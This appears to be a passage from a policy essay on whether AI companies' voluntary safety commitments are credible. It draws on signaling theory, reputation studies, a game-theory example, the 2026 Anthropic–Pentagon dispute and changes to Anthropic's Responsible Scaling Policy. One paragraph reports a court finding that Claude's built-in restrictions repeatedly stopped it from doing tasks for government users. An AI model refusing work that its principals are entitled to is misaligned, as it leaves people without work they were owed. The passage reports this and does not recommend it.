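Even when a sender spends a lot, its motive can remain unclear. Yoder's example is China's claim to much of the South China Sea. China might want the area for its natural resources or as a matter of national identity, which would matter little to the United States. Or it might want military power in the region and control of shipping, which would matter a great deal. A government trying to hide its real aim would claim the more harmless one.

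AI companies are tempted to do the opposite and describe ordinary business spending as a sacrifice for safety. Better computer security can stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but it also protects trade secrets. Research into making a model follow instructions reliably makes the model safer in some respects, but also easier to sell.

Safety spending that also increases sales is a poorer signal, because careful and careless companies both gain the extra sales. Suppose that a system for monitoring misuse costs a careful company 80 and a careless one 120, while trust is worth 100 to each. Only the careful company would install it. If the system also brings each company 40 in new business, the careless one gains 20 by installing it too, so installing it no longer distinguishes the two. Yoder notes that the side benefits of military spending, by contrast, make a threat more believable,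 because weapons are useful to a state that intends to fight and of little use to one that would back down.

The public may still be better off when safety attracts customers. In the example, both companies now monitor misuse, and each would lose 40 in business by switching the system off. Officials can infer less from the installation about what either company intends, but they have more reason to expect the monitoring to continue, at least for as long as customers will pay for it.

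Outsiders need to know the net cost to judge which case they are looking at, and they rarely do. A privately held American company generally does not have to publish its accounts. A listed company reports its total research spending, but need not separate work on safety from work on products. Outsiders sometimes cannot check even a numerical promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power. A company can therefore stress the size of its sacrifice to officials and the commercial benefits to investors, and neither audience can easily check. Governments also keep some budgets secret, but a legislature normally has to approve the spending and can ask where the money went.

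### Charters, trusts and other devices that bind

A sender can make a promise more believable by giving up some power to change it. How much this helps depends on who can undo the arrangement. The table shows the usual position in the United States. For companies, it uses the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated.

| Device | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|
| Presidential order or accord | The president, or the next one, acting alone |
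| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto |
| Treaty | The parties can amend it together, and one can often withdraw; presidents have done so without a vote in Congress |
| Company policy | Management or the board, usually at any time |
| Contract | The parties together, unless its terms let one of them leave |
| Company charter | The board and shareholders, normally by a majority of the votes |
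| Public benefit status | The board and shareholders, normally by a majority of the votes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large enough majority of shareholders, even if the trustees object |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. This status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't require them to do so. The public can't sue directors over how they balance these interests. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can.

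Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some power over the company to trustees with no financial interest in it. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it had five seats and was to gain the right to choose a majority of the board over time. The trustees choose directors but do not decide whether to release a model. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic explained this as a safeguard for an experimental design, but it also means that the investors the Trust is supposed to restrain could remove its power over them if enough of them agreed.

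The critic summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that Anthropic's governance would hold under pressure. The closest precedent supports that doubt. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody amended its charter to stop it, but it still had to reverse the dismissal. The board was not enforcing a particular safety promise, so the precedent shows only that formal control can fail when the people a company depends on side with its chief executive.

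A contract with an outsider is often harder to escape than any of these internal arrangements, because the company cannot change it by persuading its own shareholders. A court can also order a company to pay damages for breaking a contract, whereas no court can reliably force a powerful state to honour a treaty. An AI company could therefore bind itself more tightly than a government can, but not through a voluntary commitment that is only a public statement. However, the other party to a contract can agree to waive it. If a developer promised safety tests in a contract with a customer, the two of them could drop the requirement without asking the public it was meant to protect.

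### Promises that may not survive an election

The government may be no more reliable than the companies. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump's accord with the companies has no basis in statute, and his term ends in January 2029. The next president could abandon it, and Congress could pass stricter rules before then.

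An unreliable government can weaken a company's promise. Suppose a developer accepts costly audits in return for officials' assurance that they will not seek binding rules. If the developer expects the next administration to impose rules anyway, it gains less by cooperating now. If it expects the next administration to lose interest, it has less to fear from letting the audits lapse.

A founder may stay in charge longer than any president, so a company could in principle make a more durable promise. But presidential elections follow a fixed schedule, while a company's leadership or ownership can change without warning.

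### When several audiences read the same signal

Foreign governments draw conclusions from an AI company's actions, as do customers and officials at home. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a system from Google-owned DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. The analysts repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state, although the company was based in London. American military contracts with AI developers make such interpretations more plausible.

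*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists "contextuality" as a problem for signals of good intentions: the same signal can mean different things from different perspectives. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a likely case. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's DGI, describes the goal of the restriction as letting defenders prepare before similar capabilities reached "actors less committed to responsible deployment". An American bank might find that reassuring, while a rival government could see that large American companies now have a powerful tool for breaking into computers. Two months later, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, which made it even harder for outsiders to separate the company's caution from American policy.

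CSET suggests that matching messages from public and private leaders can make AI commitments more credible, while conflicting messages may cancel out. For example, a foreign government that trusted Anthropic's limits on military use would have had reason to reconsider when the Pentagon refused to accept them. Unless the law protects a company's right to refuse, the company can make promises only about its own behavior, not about what its government will do with the technology.

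## Whether customers, investors and staff punish broken promises

In the keeping condition, R is the business a company loses when people trust it less. Economists have worked out when that loss should be enough to make a company keep its promises, and share prices from other industries show how large it has been. AI companies have a much shorter record. The most instructive episode is a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the government punished Anthropic for holding to its limits and some consumers rewarded it.

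### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court would enforce. The company in their model cares only about money. Customers cannot check quality before they buy, but if the company cheats one of them, all the others find out and never again pay it for anything above minimum quality.

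Suppose the company earns a profit of H each year by keeping its promise, over and above what its money and people could earn elsewhere. If it cheats, it earns a larger profit, C, for one year and nothing afterwards. With an interest rate of r, it stays honest when

H / r > C / (1 + r)

The left-hand side is today's value of receiving H every year for ever, and the right-hand side is today's value of receiving C once, a year from now. Rearranging gives C − H < H / r, which means the extra profit from cheating has to be smaller than the value of the future profits that cheating would destroy.

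A company that promises not to train its models on customers' data might earn $10 million a year from their trust. At 5% interest, that income is worth $200 million today. The company would keep its promise if using the data would bring in $150 million in a single year, worth about $143 million today, but break it if using the data would bring in $300 million, worth about $286 million.

A company that only covers its costs loses no profit if its customers leave, so any gain from cheating will tempt it. Customers can work this out, so they will pay such a company only for the lowest quality. Klein and Leffler conclude that a good name must earn its owner a profit, which requires a price higher than ordinary competition would allow. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people had to trust them with precious metals. Money spent on a brand can also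 keep a company honest, because the brand loses its value if customers leave.

At an interest rate of 20%, the same $10 million a year is worth only $50 million, so the company would give it up for the $150 million. A company that doubts its business will last behaves as if its interest rate were high. AI developers have some reason for doubt, because a rival's next model may take their customers within months.

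Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating is more profitable when news of it spreads poorly, when customers forget, or when new customers arrive who don't know the company's past. Keeping companies honest then takes an even higher price. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* points out that customers also have to know the seller's costs to tell whether the price leaves enough profit to keep the seller honest. Few chatbot users know what a chatbot costs to run.

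Klein and Leffler's argument also assumes that cheated customers receive something worse than they paid for. If an AI company skips a promised test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law firm that uses the model to draft contracts still gets exactly the same product, so by this argument the firm has no reason to leave.

### What share prices show

Researchers usually measure lost reputation with an event study, which looks at how a company's share price changes when bad news comes out. They estimate how the shares normally move with the rest of the market, and use this to predict how the price would have changed without the news. The abnormal return is the actual change minus the predicted change. For example, if the market rises by 1%, shares that normally follow it closely should rise by about 1%. If they fall by 2% instead, the abnormal return is about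 −3%.

For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $300 million. Some of it reflects the fines and compensation that investors expect the company to pay. If they expect these to total $100 million, the other $200 million is the reputational penalty, which is the profit investors think the company will lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms. Because the penalty is calculated as whatever is left over, it also includes any other effect that the researchers failed to subtract.

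The largest penalties follow accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news emerged. About a quarter of that loss came from investors correcting for the inflated accounts, 8.8% from expected fines and legal settlements, and the remaining two-thirds from damage to reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

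Fraud is close to a best case for this kind of punishment, because the victims are investors and investors set the share price. The figures also cover only companies that got caught. Karpoff and colleagues compare the number of enforcement cases with the number of companies that corrected their accounts, and very roughly estimate a detection rate of 40%, or 80% if half of those corrections had innocent causes. Outsiders would struggle to reach either rate in detecting broken promises about what an AI company does inside its laboratories.

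Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, compared wrongs against different groups of people. They used British cases from 2001 to 2011, when regulators normally said nothing about an investigation until it ended, then announced the offence and the fine together. Shareholder lawsuits were also rare in Britain, so investors had little need to guess at later costs. The study excluded cases in which the news had leaked or other events might have moved the share price, which left 40. The table gives the averages as a percentage of each company's market value, from the day before the announcement to the day after.

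| | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to other people (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change left after fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that had wronged their customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage policies, lost far more than they had to pay. Companies that had wronged anyone else, such as by failing to guard against money laundering, paid larger fines but suffered no detectable loss of reputation. The small gain in the last column could easily be due to chance. Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues put reputational losses at nearly nine times the fines, although their averages imply a ratio closer to five when compensation is added to the fines.

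With only 14 cases, the result is still compatible with a true average loss of 1%. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions properly, which few customers would find shocking. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points when Armour and colleagues allowed for differences such as company size and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis, but it remained statistically significant.

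Pollution is a better test, because it can do outsiders serious harm. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. A summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova gives the sample as 478 American violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148, so the comparison between losses and fines is based on less than a third of the cases.

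Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the analysis and again found no significant reputational penalty, either in the original period or in newer data. In the newer data, share prices fell less than before when news of a violation came out. Legal penalties, the main punishment for polluters, had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. Daniel Klerman published a comment on the replication in the same journal in 2020.

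These studies probably overstate what a company would lose by breaking a voluntary commitment. They measure reactions to illegal conduct, usually after an authority had investigated it, but no authority may ever confirm that an AI company broke a voluntary promise. They also don't isolate how much angrier people are because a promise was broken, which is the company's equivalent of an audience cost.

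### Promises that protect people who are not customers

AI companies make promises to both groups. A promise to keep conversations private protects paying customers, and evidence from finance suggests that breaking it could be expensive. A loss of 2.31% would be about $23 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. That is a rough upper estimate at best, because Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value.

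Promises to test models for dangerous abilities, or to keep criminals from stealing them, mainly prevent harm to third parties. An attack using a stolen model could hurt anyone, including customers. But one customer's decision to leave hardly changes that risk, while that customer bears the full burden of switching to a worse or more expensive product. The pollution evidence suggests that R for such a promise could be close to zero.

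Customers may still leave if they take the breach as a warning about how the company will treat them. Karpoff and colleagues found that fraud did more damage to the reputations of companies that relied heavily on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings with customers and suppliers. AI developers rely on many of these. For instance, a business that builds its software around a developer's model expects fair warning before the developer withdraws it, even if the contract doesn't require it. If the developer has misled officials about its safety tests, the business has reason to doubt the developer's other assurances.

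Large buyers could also give developers a commercial reason to protect outsiders by making that protection a condition of purchase. If a bank's contract requires independent testing of every new model, a developer that skips a test breaks a promise to a paying customer. The bank would have to want the testing enough to insist on it, and perhaps to pay more for it.

Legal penalties can also increase the reputational penalty for breaking a promise. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that the two are linked because observers judge a wrongdoer partly by the penalty it could expect. By that reasoning, a company that breaks a promise despite the risk of a heavy fine looks reckless or desperate, while one that faces no legal penalty reveals little about itself by doing the same. The fine and the reputational penalty may therefore rise together,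 and breaking a promise without legal backing may bring little of either.

Companies seem to care most about what consumers think. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from the years around major violations such as oil spills. Companies did more to improve their image after their misconduct came out, but typically nothing that helped the people they had harmed. They aimed these efforts at consumers whatever the violation was. An AI developer that had neglected its security might similarly find it cheaper to offer users a better free service than to fix its security.

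### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei (2026) notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was also the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still barred the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

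In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the term. Officials reportedly threatened to cut ties with Anthropic and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the threats did not change the company's position (Kanchwala, *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*, 2026).

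The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law behind one of the Pentagon's orders defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a system to spy on it or disrupt it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also barred the Pentagon's contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and gave the company six months to hand over its work.

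The formal designation was much narrower. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic reported that the letter it received on 4 March covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That left the vast majority of its customers unaffected. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

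OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, shortly after Hegseth's declaration. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government it did not think Anthropic should be labelled a risk.

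Outsiders could not check how firm these limits were. Altman said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles and "reflects them in law and policy", but The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have prevented domestic surveillance was misleading at best. If the agreement forbids only what the law already forbids, then OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", the term that Anthropic had refused.

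Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban on 26 March, and the court made its decision final in late August. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that the court found unlawful retaliation against Anthropic's speech, a denial of due process and an arbitrary use of power. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, confirmed on 3 September that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

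The label survived because the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was handling the case under the other statute. In April it declined to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted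 because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

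The government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop a voluntary commitment, whereas the usual worry is that nobody will punish a company for breaking one. The Pentagon's threats raised the gain from breaking the commitment (G in the keeping condition), because Anthropic could have saved its contract and avoided the designation by giving way. A company that cared only about money would have held out only if it expected giving in to lose it even more in customers and staff.

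Anthropic's refusal is therefore a stronger signal than its delay of Claude in 2022. The cost was public from the start, and an insincere company would have had good reason to sign. Anthropic may have hoped goodwill would win the money back, but it could hardly have counted on that while the president was ordering agencies to drop its products. But the signal covers only the two limits in dispute. In the same month, Anthropic removed the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

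Contract terms and restrictions built into a model make a company's limits more believable than a public statement does, because they are harder to abandon quietly. The D.C. Circuit, however, treated both as evidence that Claude was a risk. If the ruling stands, a developer that sells to the Pentagon will have a reason to keep its limits vague and easy to waive.

### How consumers reacted

Many consumers took Anthropic's side, at least for a few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI's announcement, uninstalls of ChatGPT in the United States rose by 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's American App Store a month earlier, reached first place that day and was still there on 3 March.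 On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

A 295% increase in uninstalls means that almost four times as many people removed the ChatGPT app as on the day before. That could still be a small share of its users. If one user in 1,000 removes the app on a normal day, a 295% rise brings the number to about four in 1,000. Sensor Tower did not publish the normal rate, so nobody can calculate the true share from its figures. Someone who deletes the app may also keep using ChatGPT on its website or keep paying for a subscription.

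The number of people using the app is more informative. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and by another 5% on the Sunday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend lull. They were down only 2% from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

Claude's rise looks dramatic partly because it started from a small base. Its American daily users grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on successive days, or about 27% in total. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times the size of Claude's. At that ratio, Claude could grow by 27% by attracting fewer than one in 200 of ChatGPT's users.

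The change mattered more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, to about 60% above Thursday's level. Some of the new subscribers may have come for other reasons. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by adding a tool for importing a chatbot's memory of its user, and the dispute gave Claude a lot of free publicity.

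Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising. They had averaged three times their earlier level since the deal. Four days of data are too few to tell whether the people who left stayed away, or what their departure cost OpenAI over the year. The keeping condition depends on the lasting loss, because a brief loss will not stop a company from breaking a promise if it expects angry customers to return within a month.

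The episode is also an imperfect test of whether customers punish broken promises. OpenAI said it had kept the same limits as Anthropic, so users were reacting to a deal they disliked or an assurance they doubted. Mass surveillance of Americans would affect American users directly, so the harm would not fall only on third parties. The dispute was also unusually easy to follow, with a public ultimatum, a well-known rival that had refused, and a free app to switch to. Few customers would notice if a developer quietly shortened its safety tests, and if several developers did so at once, customers would have no obvious alternative.

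### Staff, business buyers and investors

An AI company's staff can punish a broken promise by resigning. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic. A departure like this deprives the company of expertise and makes the broken promise better known. But the people most likely to resign over safety are also the most likely to object to the next breach, so their departure can make that breach easier. Losing them may also hurt the company less if they worked on safety rather than on the models it sells.

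Staff can also object without resigning. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The OpenAI employees were opposing the punishment of a rival whose work their employer had just taken on. But employees give up much less by signing a brief than by resigning, and the brief put no direct pressure on OpenAI to change its contract.

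A business buyer can do more damage than an individual user because it spends more. The most powerful buyer in this dispute was the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits and moved its business to a supplier it found more acceptable. Customers do not all want the same promises kept, so a commitment that attracts one group may drive away another. R can then push a company toward breaking a commitment.

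Other businesses had to decide whether they could keep using Claude. By April, contractors could not use it in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. The September ruling left contractors uncertain, as the technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company with both military and civilian customers might drop Claude to avoid having to separate the two. That would spread the punishment well beyond the contracts that the designation covers, but the number of companies that did so would have to come from Anthropic's own records.

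Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation would probably affect its revenue and investors, though a company in court has reason to stress the harm it expects (So, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion in June suggests that most investors were not put off for long. But Mythos Preview had come out in the meantime, so the valuation doesn't isolate the designation's effect.

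Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in February, so researchers cannot use an event study to measure how investors reacted that weekend. Developers such as Google and Meta are listed, but their other businesses are so large that a broken AI promise might barely move their share prices. A stock market listing by a company that mainly sells AI would provide a cleaner test, though researchers would still have to separate investors' fear of losing customers from their fear of new regulation.

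## How competition between AI companies weakens promises

A company that holds back a model for extra safety work gives up more if a rival releases a similar one first. Competition therefore raises G, the term in the keeping condition for the gain from breaking a promise. Customers seldom punish breaches that harm only outsiders, so even a moderate rise in G may make a company drop a safety promise.

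### A game between two companies

Suppose two evenly matched companies each promise not to release a model until it passes certain safety tests. If both honour the promise, each earns 3. If only one breaks it, that company takes most of the market and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. If both break it, they split the market but run a greater risk of accidents, and each earns 2. The table shows what one company earns with no penalty for breaking the promise and with two sizes of expected penalty. The figures are invented.

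| | Rival honours | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Break it, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Break it, penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Break it, penalty of 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With no penalty, each company does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. If the rival honours the promise, a company earns 4 by breaking it and 3 by honouring it, so the gain from breaking it, G, is 1. If the rival breaks it, the company earns 2 by breaking it and 0 by honouring it, so G is 2. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies break the promise and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both honoured it.

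With a penalty of 1.5, which lies between those two values, a company does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival honours the promise, honouring it yields 3 and breaking it yields 2.5. If the rival breaks it, honouring yields 0 and breaking yields 0.5. Both companies honouring the promise and both breaking it are therefore outcomes that can last once the companies expect them. If a company thinks its rival will honour the promise with probability *p*, honouring yields 3*p* on average and breaking yields 2*p* + 0.5, so it will honour the promise only if *p* is above one half. With a penalty of 1.2, it would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival will honour the promise. Once the penalty exceeds 2, honouring is best whatever the rival does.

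A real penalty for breaking a promise may shrink when rivals break it too. Customers who would leave the only company to break a promise have nowhere better to go if every company has broken it. The company would then lose the least business when it most needs deterring. A fine set by law would not shrink in this way.

The computer scientist The Anh Han and three co-authors studied a larger version of this problem in a 2022 paper. In their model, many developers race to dominate a field, and each can work safely or take risks to go faster. A risk-taker may have an accident that wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Han and his co-authors found that punishing all risk-taking could do harm, because in some races the risks are small and society gains from speed. Results were better when developers could choose whether to sign an agreement to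 work safely, and only signatories that cheated were punished. This approach did better in every type of short race they considered, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing.

The result supports voluntary commitments only if they are binding and someone catches and punishes violators, as in the model. Most AI companies' promises meet neither condition. The model is also theoretical, so it does not show how large a real penalty would need to be. Developers in the model have a reason to be cautious because a careless developer that causes an accident loses its own winnings. That reason is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

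### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the policy institute GovAI, reports that the policy was the first frontier safety framework and that 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, would require the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. In a passage quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

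This promise was easy to make in 2023 because chatbots were still far from the higher capability levels and Anthropic had left the safeguards for those levels largely undefined. G would become large only if Anthropic's models approached a level whose safeguards the company could not provide.

The policy always contained an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This condition could cover any competitor that was less careful than Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government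 to act.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's was, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a model but not when the rival is about to pass a threshold. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

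Anthropic also made smaller changes. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said that the few employees able to do so did not significantly affect the risk.

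By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both the threshold and the commitment to pause.

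### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic used to list protection against theft by governments with powerful intelligence services among its own future requirements. The policy now recommends it to the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation alone.

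The unilateral commitments are more modest. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. The reports must cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if these pose significant extra risks. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only in limited circumstances.

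A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

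Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A of the policy sets out three cases.

| What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
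| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second case is the strategy that suits a penalty of 1.5 in the two-company game, which is to honour the promise if the rival does. But it applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic can obtain strong evidence of them. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting both conditions, the chance that all five do is only about 33%. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if it has a close rival with poor safeguards, which is when competitive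 pressure is likely to be greatest.

Anthropic later restored some of the language about pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases Appendix A does not cover. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, since it could always claim to have considered a pause and decided against it.

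### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic argued mainly that safety depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it dropped the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure.

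Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide, and the capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.

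Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped devise such policies in 2023 before joining Anthropic, and is married to the company's president. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) argues that the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

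This problem is serious when a company decides for itself whether its promise has come due, because a larger penalty for breaking the promise openly also gives the company more reason to deny that the threshold has been reached. The company also controls the evidence of a breach, which lets it lower q, the chance in the keeping condition that others find out.

Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In terms of the game, such a company might earn only 1.5 if everyone held back, because it would remain behind, but 2 if everyone raced, so it would gain nothing from a joint promise. Even if its rival kept the promise, the company could earn 4 by breaking its own, and only a penalty above 2.5 would deter it. The leaders cannot persuade such a company to hold back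 just by setting a good example.

### The charge of broken faith

Critics objected more to how Anthropic and its staff had described the old policy than to the new policy itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger later defended his reply as a claim about what the conditions were, not a prediction that they would never change.

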